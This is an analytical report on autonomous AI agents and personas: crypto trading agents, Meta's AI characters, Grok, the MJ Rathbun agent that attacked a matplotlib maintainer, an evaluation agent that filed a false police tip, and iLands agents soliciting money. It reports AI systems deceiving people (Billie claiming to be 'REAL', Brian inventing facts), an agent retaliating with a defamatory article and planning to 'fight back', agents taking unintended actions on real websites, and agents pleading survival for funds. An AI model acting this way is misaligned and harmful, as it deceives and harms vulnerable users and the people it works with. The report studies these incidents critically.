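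*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) addresses the concern about agents more directly, using a simulated stock market. One program traded on the mood of social media posts written by a language model, while another learned by trial and error to maximise its own reward. The results suggested that the learning program could raise its returns by controlling the posts in the first program's feed. Nobody had instructed it to manipulate anything, and it had no information about what its actions meant. But its only target was a program that traded on that feed, which is much easier to manipulate than a crowd of human traders with other sources.

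### Who traded and who profited

The best data on autonomy come from Yu and colleagues, two of whom work at the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital and one at the blockchain company Ava Labs. From more than 1,900 AI-related projects, they chose ten investment agents, favouring the largest of each type. Only three traded actively with pooled money, while two put funds into passive, interest-earning strategies and five gave advice or ran simulations. Four had public wallets, but even for those the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started a given trade.

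In interviews, the Eliza team also said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform were basic connections to other services and that few could carry out advanced trades. These admissions are fairly convincing because developers have an incentive to exaggerate what their agents can do.

The same study estimated profits and losses for 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 Solana projects, up to February 2026. It reconstructed trades from daily balances, assumed that people sold their oldest tokens first and valued unsold tokens at the latest price. Four of the projects show the pattern:

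| Project | Wallets | Median result | In profit | At a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | −$3.93 | 26.1% | 66.6% |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | −$0.01 | 35.8% | 53.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | 6.2% | 78.1% |

The typical holder lost a few dollars or less, while the top 1 per cent of profitable wallets took 81.4 per cent of the profits, about $1.8 billion. The study's main figure, a combined net loss of $191.7 million, is less reliable. Aiccelerate DAO, with about 1 per cent of the wallets, accounts for roughly $166 million of that loss, based on multiplying its average result by its number of wallets. The method also treats free tokens as purchases at the price on the day they were received, so an insider given a large amount near the peak would appear to have lost a huge sum. The share of wallets at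 a loss is a better guide because a few very large accounts can't distort it.

### The case for token-funded agents and the case against

Promoters point out that, unlike most human influencers, an agent can answer followers at any hour and has a wallet anyone can inspect. Four Pillars also liked the idea of agents paying people for useful contributions and of fans owning a share of the agent they support. Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2025* presents the tokens as a way for people anywhere to share in an agent's economic success. The ownership argument is weak, though, as long as an agent earns little for its holders to share. The wallet argument is better but incomplete, because the operator chooses which wallet to announce.

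Critics see agent-promoted tokens as a new form of pump and dump, in which insiders buy a cheap asset, talk it up and sell to the people they have persuaded. An agent can promote its own token all day, and readers may not know how much its operator holds, although disclosure rules for paid promotion can apply to the operator. Protos called the funds "AI-washing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are. Yu and colleagues found a rapid rise, a collapse and losses for late buyers, as in known pump and dumps, but they attributed this pattern to excitement about AI and did not accuse the platforms of engineering it.

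Accusations of fraud have to be made project by project, because the price charts of an honest failure and a fraud can look identical. Evidence of fraud would come from insiders' wallets, private messages or false claims about the technology. The lawsuits against ai16z and Zerebro allege some of this. According to the public record, aixbt was a commentator with a stake in its own token and poor security, which falls well short of fraud.

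### What was left in 2026

Virtuals outlasted most of its competitors. Among 13 projects with listed tokens, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) found that Virtuals, at $409 million, held about 90 per cent of the total market value, while most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million. LUNA was worth about $6.2 million in April, according to Zerion. When Walters declared the ai16z token dead in August, The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* valued it at about $305,000, though that figure may count only old tokens that holders had never exchanged.

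The surviving agents increasingly sell services. The aixbt agent offers its trend signals to people and other agents, and HOL's *Agent Profile Luna* describes the former pop singer as a "campaign orchestrator" that produces memes and videos for other token projects. Tiger Research reports that Virtuals itself has begun funding robotics companies.

Agents also kept creating tokens where few people were watching. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) found that 62.8 per cent of 2.19 million Moltbook posts were commands to mint tokens. The agents that sent them rarely joined the site's conversations.

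## AI characters that Meta runs on Facebook and Instagram

Meta has run AI characters on its own platforms, mainly Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, since September 2023. Unlike the crypto operators, who had to compete for attention on a site someone else owned, Meta decides how widely a character's posts spread, what label they carry and whether anyone can block them. It also earns advertising revenue from the time people spend on its apps. Even so, the first characters did not become popular. Meta dropped the celebrity versions in July 2024 and deleted the remaining original profiles in January 2025, after a public outcry. In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of a man who had set out to meet a character that was still running. A year later, Meta stopped letting people create new characters.

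These characters are only partly agents. They mostly answer people who message them. The early profiles also posted pictures, but public reporting doesn't establish whether software or Meta's staff decided what to post and when.

### The first cast and AI Studio

Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) announced 28 characters alongside Meta AI, its general assistant. Many used celebrities' faces. Snoop Dogg appeared as a Dungeon Master, Tom Brady as a sports debater called Bru, and Kendall Jenner as Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". Meta said it wanted AIs with more personality and opinions than an assistant that only answers questions, and that talking to them should feel like talking to familiar people. It also said that users' conversations would help improve its models.

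*Meta’s AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D’Amelio and Tom Brady* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that within days the characters were disparaging products and brands that the real celebrities promoted. Meta compared the celebrities to actors playing film roles, but critics told Fortune (2023) that younger users might miss the distinction. They also worried that lifelike bots would blur the line between the real world and one funded by advertising. A Meta spokesman called a comparison with tobacco "absurd" because Meta's apps "add value to peoples' lives".

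The celebrity characters lasted ten months. Meta launched AI Studio, a tool for making characters, on 29 July 2024, and just afterwards Peters reported in The Verge that the celebrity characters had been shut down. Meta (2024) said anyone could use AI Studio to invent a character, such as a dog that gives affirmations, and keep it private or share it. Instagram creators could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer common messages from fans. Its replies would be labelled, and creators could turn it off.

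AI Studio splits the operator's job between the user, who writes the persona, and Meta, which supplies the model, pays to run it and can shut it down. On 10 August 2026, Meta stopped letting users create or edit characters, but it kept existing ones active and began moving them to newer models. A character's behaviour can therefore change after its author can no longer correct it.

### The outcry over Liv and Grandpa Brian

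In late December 2024, Connor Hayes, then Meta's vice president for generative AI products, told the Financial Times that the company expected AIs to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". The AIs would have bios and profile pictures and would share their own content. The Decoder's *Meta envisions social networks where AI characters coexist alongside human accounts* quotes the interview. Hayes said the aim was to make the apps "more entertaining and engaging", according to GZERO Media. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told investors in October that AI-generated material would become a new category of content in feeds, Fortune (2024) reported.

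Hayes said users had by then made hundreds of thousands of characters, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to flood social media with AI-generated users and content* (2025) reports that the vast majority were private. The blog Pixel Envy objected that a feed full of AI accounts would leave even less room for friends and family.

People who went looking for AI accounts found the old ones. Liv's profile described a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller" and showed pictures of children who did not exist. Grandpa Brian was supposed to be a retired African-American entrepreneur, born in Harlem in 1938. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, by CNN's Morrow, notes that Liv's profile carried the label "AI managed by Meta" and that its pictures had small watermarks. Critics therefore objected less to secrecy than to a company inventing a Black, queer identity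 for a product, which some called "digital blackface as a service", according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). Users also complained that they could not block or report the accounts.

Meta began deleting the profiles on Friday, 3 January 2025. It told CNN that Hayes had described a long-term vision, not a new product, that the profiles belonged to an early experiment, and that removing them would fix a "bug" that had stopped people from blocking them. Reporting by 404 Media supports the first two points. *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* called the profiles old and "a colossal failure". Willison (2025) quotes the outlet as saying that all of them had stopped posting ten months earlier because almost everyone ignored them.

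Axios counts 28 deleted profiles, including Liv's, but Meta probably deleted far fewer in January. CNN's search found at least three. The 2023 cast also had 28 characters, most of which had disappeared by the summer of 2024, according to *Meta AI profiles deleted after shocking user interactions go viral* (Gülen, 2025), which summarises a Guardian report.

### What the characters said about their makers

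Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, asked Liv who had built it. Liv replied that they were "10 white men, 1 white woman, and 1 Asian male", none of them Black. In further replies described in Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts*, Liv called this a "pretty glaring omission" and said that its programming treated white as the default identity and that it changed its backstory according to the user's perceived ethnicity.

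People shared these answers as if an insider had leaked them, and Fortune headlined its report *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025). But a language model has no memory of the people who built it. It could give a correct headcount only if the figures were in its training data or its instructions, and a persona prompt is unlikely to include staff numbers by race and sex. Without that information, a model still produces an answer that fits the question. Attiah asked how the team expected to improve representation without Black people, so a confession was the natural continuation.

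Brian's answers are more useful for judging reliability because Morrow could check them. The bot first said its makers had interviewed 100 retirees through a nonprofit called Seniors Share Wisdom. No such nonprofit existed, and the bot admitted this when Morrow pressed it. Under questioning, it also changed its account of its developers from "African American lead developers" to an Indian-American lead developer, with an imaginary daughter as consultant. Brian dated its debut to 2020, three years before Meta launched the characters. It also said it had been deceiving people for two years, which doesn't match a 2020 debut.

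When Morrow asked whether Meta had created Brian to drive profit, the bot replied that Meta wanted engagement and advertising revenue from older users' emotional attachment. This may well be true, but the reason to believe it is what Hayes said about engagement, since the bot would probably have agreed with many other suggestions. Morrow called Brian "hardly a reliable narrator", and Meta did not answer when she asked whether the bot's story was credible.

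Outside researchers could have tested Liv's claim about changing its backstory by opening many fresh conversations, varying only the cues about the user's ethnicity, and comparing the answers. After the deletion, only Meta could run that test. Checking the headcount would take staffing records rather than repeated chats, because a model can give the same invented answer every time.

### Big sis Billie

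Meta kept a version of Jenner's character on Messenger after withdrawing the celebrity characters. It replaced Jenner's likeness with a picture of another dark-haired woman and renamed the character "Big sis Billie", but kept the opening message. The Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes what happened when Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, began talking to it.

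Wongbandue, who had a stroke in 2017, was having bouts of confusion. His first message was "T", apparently a typo. Billie's replies soon turned flirtatious, although he never asked for romance and told the bot he was confused. It proposed meeting in person. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it answered "I'm REAL", then gave him a New York address and a door code. On 25 March 2025 he hurried out after dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

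The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, lists the case in *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) and attributes the injury and death directly to the chatbot's deception. Judging by the transcript, he almost certainly went out because of the invitation. But the fall itself was an accident, and the darkness, his hurry and his health may all have contributed to it.

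Meta put a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages, and it showed the letters "AI" in small type under the character's name throughout. But Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and a blue check mark, Meta's sign that a profile is authentic, stayed beside the picture. A confused person who asks "are you real?" will probably give more weight to the reply than to the small "AI" label.

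Horwitz also obtained Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for staff and contractors on what the chatbots could say. It placed no restriction on bots claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. It allowed false medical advice, because no policy required accuracy, and it allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". After Reuters asked about the document, Meta confirmed that it was authentic and removed the passages about children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, although staff had used the document to decide which behaviour was acceptable. Meta still allowed romantic roleplay with adults. It declined to comment on Wongbandue's death.

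Employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected pressure to increase engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg complained to managers in 2024 that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Zuckerberg has publicly argued that most people have fewer friends than they would like, and that digital companions will probably complement human relationships without replacing them.

Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, accepted that a chatbot can be a reasonable place to vent or seek advice. She objected to the business incentive, arguing that the surest way to keep people coming back is to exploit their wish for affirmation. Wongbandue's widow also thought AI might help lonely people, but asked why it had to flirt with them.

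### Restrictions for teenagers

Attorneys general from 44 US jurisdictions responded quickly to the passages about children, writing to several AI companies and singling out Meta, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested Meta's chatbots and found that they regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real and failed to respond safely to talk of self-harm.

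On 17 October 2025, the Meta executives Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced controls that would let parents block some or all characters and see the topics their children discussed with them. They said teenagers could already reach only a limited set of characters, on subjects such as sport and education. On 23 January 2026, Meta announced a temporary worldwide pause on teenagers' access to all existing characters while it built a new version. Adults kept their access, but the pause also covers people who give an adult birthday if Meta's software classifies them as teenagers. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, noted that the announcement came days before Meta's trial in New Mexico.

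Meta's general assistant remained available to teenagers. In July 2026, Meta added alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with the assistant (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October, it let parents using the separate Meta AI app see the topics of their children's chats but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

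On 26 August, Meta (2026) announced a much larger settlement with 52 attorneys general. It includes about $18 billion in payments and a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. The announced terms do not mention AI characters. They exempt direct messages from the time limits, and this exemption might also apply to AI characters if teenagers regain access to them in their message inboxes. Whitford and Miller (2026) report in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* that Colorado's attorney general called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement.

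### The platform as operator

Meta's characters are easier to deal with than independent agents in that their operator is known. Nobody had to investigate who ran Liv. But Meta also has powers on Facebook and Instagram that Andy Ayrey, Truth Terminal's operator, never had on X.

| | Independent operator | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Competes under the platform's rules | Sets the rules and could favour its own characters |
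| Labels | Follows the platform's design | Designs the labels and chooses where they appear |
| Blocking | Can't stop users from blocking the account | Can leave out the block button |
| Data | Has its agent's logs and public replies | Can record chats and what users do afterwards on its apps |
| Income | Tokens, fees, donations or nothing | Mostly advertising |

There is no public evidence that Meta boosted its characters' posts, and the failure of the 2023 profiles suggests that any boost was weak. Meta could measure how its characters affect time spent on the app by showing their posts to a random half of users and comparing the two halves. Outsiders can't run that experiment or see the results if Meta has run it.

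Reporters can show that a behaviour occurred and that the rules allowed it, but they cannot measure how common it was. Wongbandue's conversations became public only because his family opened his phone. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta characters and found that they often suggested meetings unprompted. If only one conversation in 10,000 led to such a suggestion, someone who held 50 conversations would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing one. The behaviour must therefore have been fairly common, at least with users who kept chatting as the reporter did. Meta could find the rate by searching its logs. The August settlement creates a foundation that will receive data from consenting users for research on teenagers' well-being, but it is unclear from the announcement whether this will include chats with AI.

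### Grok and Meta AI as public reply accounts

On X, people can tag the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies in the public thread. Two incidents in 2025 showed how much an operator's instructions affect those replies. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt. In July, it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, which xAI blamed on a code update that had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people. Users noticed both changes within hours because the replies were public. A similar change in a private companion chatbot could go unnoticed for much longer.

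In May 2026, Meta began testing a Meta AI account on Threads, its rival to X. Users in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore could tag the account for an answer, but everyone on Threads could see its profile and nobody could block it. Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot* reported that the complaint became the top trend on Threads, with more than a million posts. The Verge reported that many of the angry replies went to Connor Hayes, who by then ran Threads.

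Meta had called the missing block option a bug in January 2025. This time, it pointed users to muting and a "not interested" button, so an oversight is unlikely. The Next Web (2026) reported that in late July the account was also posting its own content in the five test countries, where users still could not block it. Blocking would let users avoid the account and give the public a rough measure of how unwelcome it is. Bluesky, a smaller network, let users block an AI assistant's account, which quickly became the second most blocked on the site.

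Meta has meanwhile turned to a more capable kind of agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse, launched in September, as working on long tasks with its own browser, on a computer in Meta's cloud. Users choose its name, avatar and communication style.

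## The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small code change to matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because an AI agent had submitted it. The agent then published an article that named him and accused him of prejudice. Meta openly ran its characters, but nobody claimed this agent until its operator came forward anonymously six days after the article. The operator denied ordering the attack. The denial is probably true, though much of the evidence comes from the operator.

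### The code change and the rule against agents

Programmers propose changes to an open-source project through a pull request, which a maintainer either merges into the code or closes. The agent opened its request on 10 February. *PR #31132*, a copy of the request kept by the AI safety reference site Longterm Wiki, shows that the agent proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in places where the swap was supposed to be safe. In the benchmarks the agent quoted, the change cut the time for one call by 36 per cent in one test, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds (millionths of a second), and by 24 per cent in another.

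In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts, Shambaugh explains that he, not the agent, found this improvement, ran the benchmarks and wrote up the solution, which took longer than making the change would have. He deliberately left the change itself undone as a "good first issue", an easy task that helps new programmers learn how the project works. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged anyone's version.

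Matplotlib's rules already prohibited the agent's request. They required contributors who used AI to fully understand their changes and be able to explain them, and they banned posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Shambaugh attributes the policy to a surge of poor contributions from coding agents, which was straining the volunteers who review code, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of his first post.

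On 23 February a developer proposed that NuttX, an open-source operating system, copy matplotlib's rule almost word for word. Jehudi (2026), replying on the NuttX mailing list, called the last part of the rule, the ban on agents, too strict. Jehudi saw having an agent submit the work as a natural next step and wanted to penalise only low-value posts. A later version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* still bars agents from dealing with the project directly. It also makes contributors responsible for whatever their AI tools produce and asks them to disclose any use of AI.

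### The article and the apology

The agent described what it did next in a log on its blog, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and past pull requests, and found at least seven performance improvements that the project had merged. It based its charge of hypocrisy on one comparison: "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed". But Shambaugh himself had measured the 36 per cent speedup, for a change he could have made but had left for a beginner.

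The article, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, was about 1,100 words long. By Shambaugh's account, the agent attributed his decision to ego, insecurity and fear of competition, called it discrimination, and presented invented details as fact. It had also searched the wider internet for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". It then posted a link to the article in the pull request thread with the line "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison (2026) quotes. The agent's log listed "Fight back" among its lessons, and its plans included recording future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

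Shambaugh replied in the thread that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct, and that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban. In its apology, which Longterm Wiki reproduces as *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent called its response "personal and unfair" and promised to read a project's policies before contributing. Several of the lessons it listed, such as respecting the burden on reviewers and asking for clarification, match points in Shambaugh's reply.

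The attack stayed online after the apology. The apology and the log are both dated 11 February but contain opposite lessons. A model that continues from the latest text in its input could easily produce both, so neither post is good evidence that the agent had a settled attitude.

The article persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. Most of these appeared where someone had linked to the agent's article rather than to his account or the full thread. The estimate is his own impression of comments about himself, but the pattern is believable because those readers had seen only the agent's side.

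### Ars Technica's invented quotations

The technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate material could become "part of a persistent public record". His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that someone at Ars had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

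Shambaugh thought Ars handled the error well. Its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the more than 1,300 people who commented on the site's statement knew whom to be angry with. Nobody could yet put the same pressure on whoever ran MJ Rathbun.

### The operator's statement

The operator then wrote to explain the setup, calling it "a kind of social experiment", and Shambaugh published long extracts. MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent with its own accounts, running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. Its main job was to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator had it schedule reminders to look for projects, check GitHub for mentions and respond to comments. It also had to blog often so that the operator could read about its work without getting messages from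 it.

The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was at least sometimes checking in before it replied, and this instruction moved its replies from the approved level towards the unwatched one.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" once the complaints came in. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but it comes between two denials, so a missing "not" is far more likely than a confession. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why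 the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which makes the case harder to investigate.

The persona file was an edited version of OpenClaw's default. It opened by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions, to champion free speech, not to stand down when it was right, and not to let humans or other AIs "bully or intimidate" it. Under "The Only Real Rule", it was instructed not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. The file contained no order to attack anyone and no attempt to disable a model's safety training. Shambaugh thought the most remarkable thing about the file was how ordinary it was.

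### Who decided to attack

After the statement, Shambaugh gave odds on three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval | 75% |
| The operator ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% |

The 75 per cent includes the possibility that the persona file primed the agent to be hostile. The operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. Shambaugh thought both had probably contributed.

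The activity record is strong evidence against a human impostor. Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found a 59-hour block, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The article appeared eight hours into this period. One person could hardly have kept up that activity, or researched and written consecutive posts of about 1,000 words so quickly. The style also suggests that a model wrote the posts, because they had the headings, lists and uniform tone of AI text, whereas the operator's statement was rambling and contained spelling mistakes.

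Shambaugh also took the 59 hours of activity as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity shows that software was running the account, but an agent would have been active that long whether or not its operator wanted an attack. The operator could have requested the attack in a private one-line message in the seventh hour without leaving a trace on GitHub.

The evidence on that narrower point is thinner. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if its operator had wanted to cause trouble. Nobody had much reason to expect the article to attract attention. The agent also wrote in a GitHub comment that its operator's advice not to waste effort on arguments came only after the incident. However, an operator who ordered the attack could also have ordered the apology once things went badly. In the same comment, the agent also claimed to have deployed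 itself.

Money is a possible motive, since someone created a RATHBUN memecoin an hour or two after the story became popular on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh suspected that outsiders had created the coin. He is probably right, as strangers had turned Truth Terminal's posts into coins just as quickly.

Shambaugh also gave weight to the persona file because the operator's copy matched one the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to the agent's blog and may have supplied both copies. In his third post, Shambaugh had still said it was unclear whether the operator directed the attack. Most of the new evidence behind his 75 per cent estimate came from the operator, who had reason to deny directing it.

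The statement deserves some credit because it admits to careless supervision, which a person inventing a defence might have left out. An unprompted attack also requires no hidden motive, only an agent with a blog, a combative persona file and permission to answer as it liked. An unprompted attack is therefore the best explanation, but I put the odds over a directed attack closer to two to one than to Shambaugh's almost four to one.

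Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, shared Shambaugh's summary on his security blog, where one reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He's right that the public record can't prove it was. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well launch such an attack on its own, but pointed out that it would be very easy to prompt one to do it.

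Évelyne, a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, found the attack too different from the agent's other posts. She suggested that the operator was role-playing through the character and took the rejection personally. Her theory fits the known facts, but the change of tone is weak evidence for it. An agent instructed not to stand down might also sound different after someone rejected it for being an AI.

OpenClaw's complete record for 10 and 11 February should show whether the operator sent an instruction. An operator could edit that record, so the model providers' logs would be better evidence, even if incomplete. Researchers could also give many new agents, running on a range of models, the same persona file, job and rejection, and count how many publish an attack. If one in ten did, the attack could be explained without assuming the operator ordered it, but if none did in a thousand runs, the operator's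 denial would be much harder to believe.

The file has clues about who made it combative. Models seldom misspell words, so a person probably wrote "Your a scientific programming God!" and the line on free speech, which includes "ammendment". The operator claimed not to know when the free speech line entered the file. "Don't stand down", which may have mattered more, has no such mistake. The agent could have added that line, since the file included an invitation for the agent to edit it and the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

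Shambaugh argued that the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference. If the operator ordered the attack, one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. If nobody ordered it, software had attacked a person who stood in its way. The result is much the same for the target, but the distinction matters for preventing further attacks, because the number of directed attacks depends on how many operators are malicious, and the number of unprompted ones depends on how many are careless. What the operator knew could also matter in a defamation claim.

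### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A developer that keeps its own logs can show with much less doubt who did what. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost 12 weeks later. They found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and described the impact of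 the cases found so far as minimal.

### How often agents do this

The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* records the MJ Rathbun affair as a single incident. One incident proves that such an attack can happen, but it is almost no evidence of how often it does. It is consistent with one attack per hundred rejections of an agent's code, or one per million. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many times maintainers have rejected agents' code and how many attacks went unreported.

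Cases also become public for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Shambaugh recognised the account as an agent, knew how OpenClaw worked, and had time to draft a long reply the same day. Another maintainer might have told no one. Researchers could estimate how common such attacks are from GitHub's public records by taking a random sample of pull requests that agents had opened and maintainers had closed, then reading what each agent posted afterwards.

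## Agents that pitch editors and ask for interviews

In autumn 2026, AI agents began applying for freelance writing jobs and offering stories to editors, usually saying that they were AI. At least one could write acceptable copy, but they did much worse when they needed a person to answer questions. Months earlier, a news site called The Wire by Acutus had sent interview requests under the name of a human reporter who doesn't seem to exist.

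In October, Kate Knibbs reported on AI agents that pitch stories to editors in WIRED's "AI Agents Are Trying to Be Journalists Now". They included Jayden, Sam and Zack, which were pitching reported stories and investigative features, according to the summary in MATR's *AI Agents Trying to Be Real-Life Journalists* (2026). *The bots can write. Nobody will talk* (Pachal, 2026) reports that Knibbs traced three of the agents she profiled to a single human creator and found editors receiving AI pitches every day. Counting names can therefore overstate the number of operators, since pitches from three new freelancers may come from one person's software.

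### iLands

Many of the pitches came through iLands, a platform that lets people set up agents and supplies what the agents need to work online. According to *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026), the agents email journalists, lawyers and academics to offer small services for a fee, and the earnings can pay for the tokens of text that their models process. *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks* (Neylon, 2026) reports that each agent starts with an allowance but has to earn real money to keep going. Crypto operators had covered their models' costs by attracting buyers to a coin, whereas iLands agents have to find customers.

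The agents' offers included a $20 fact-check, descriptions of footage from unsecured surveillance cameras, and an agent's account of how it "feels" about AI regulation. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), freelance writer Ernie Smith describes an email from "Leo Ashford" that corrected a myth on his website's error page and then offered to sell him research. He received more than a dozen such offers in three days, at around $25 a job, and resented them because he needed the work himself. IFLScience also received pitches, and its *iLands* (2026) captioned a picture of one "We do accept pitches, just not from chatbots".

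Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness and welfare, counted roughly 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most then asked for a donation or paid work. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The company added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed, and said it was considering rate limits and ways to stop several agents from writing to the same person.

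Tang's explanation is plausible. Any agent that needs money and looks for people who care about AI minds will soon find Sebo, so dozens could pick him without anyone coordinating them. But iLands made the agents depend on income to operate and let them email strangers. Asking strangers for money is an obvious step in that position, even if nobody assigned it. The company's logs could show how many owners told their agents to contact academics and how many agents came up with the idea themselves.

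In some of the emails, agents presented their token budget as a matter of life and death. An agent called Yun wrote to the news site Futurism that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and had received no orders in 26 days. It called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, notes that Yun's profile picture looks like a preteen child. An agent stops when it runs out of tokens, but its files can stay on a server until somebody pays to run it again. An agent can therefore be honest about being an AI and still mislead people about what would happen without their $20. Yun also wrote that it had not pitched to one outlet because of its policy against AI-written submissions. If that is true, Yun showed more restraint than MJ Rathbun did with matplotlib.

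Emails like these can pay for themselves even if almost everyone ignores them. Suppose each one costs an agent ten cents in tokens. A single $25 job then pays for 250 emails. If each recipient spends 20 seconds reading and deleting one, the emails take up nearly an hour and a half of other people's time, for which the agent pays nothing.

The size of the operation is unclear. The company said in August that more than 700 of its agents had their own X accounts, according to Tangermann. He could not verify Tang's identity or Tang's claim to have been a head of product at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. The email counts come from a few people who write about technology or AI, and the agents seem to have chosen them for that reason, so editors in other fields may have received fewer emails or none. Coverage continued after the complaints in September. In a 4 December column, Neylon,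 a reporter in Dublin, described iLands agents that had tried to give her reporting tasks and lectured her on ethics.

### Ash, Winnie and Zack Addy

The Media Copilot, a publication about AI in journalism, advertised for a freelance writer and heard from at least four respondents that said they were AI agents. One had no published work and tried to sell the staff a $450 package of desk research. Another, named Ash, came through iLands. It opened with "Up front: I'm an AI agent, not a person" and offered to write a sample.

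Pete Pachal took up the offer and asked for a 500-word guide to how newsrooms can use Zapier, a tool that connects apps. The draft arrived within a day. He thought it would have been potentially publishable if it had come from an inexperienced freelancer, once someone fitted it to the house style, checked every fact and removed a few signs of AI writing. This was an easy test, since everything a guide to Zapier needs is already on the web, and the assessment is one editor's opinion of one draft.

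Ash could produce a usable draft, but that didn't make it worth hiring. Pachal pointed out that he could quickly build something that wrote as well, and that other journalists had already done so. One at Fortune had produced more than 600 stories with AI's help. An outside agent is worth a fee only if it offers something a newsroom can't get from its own subscription to a similar model.

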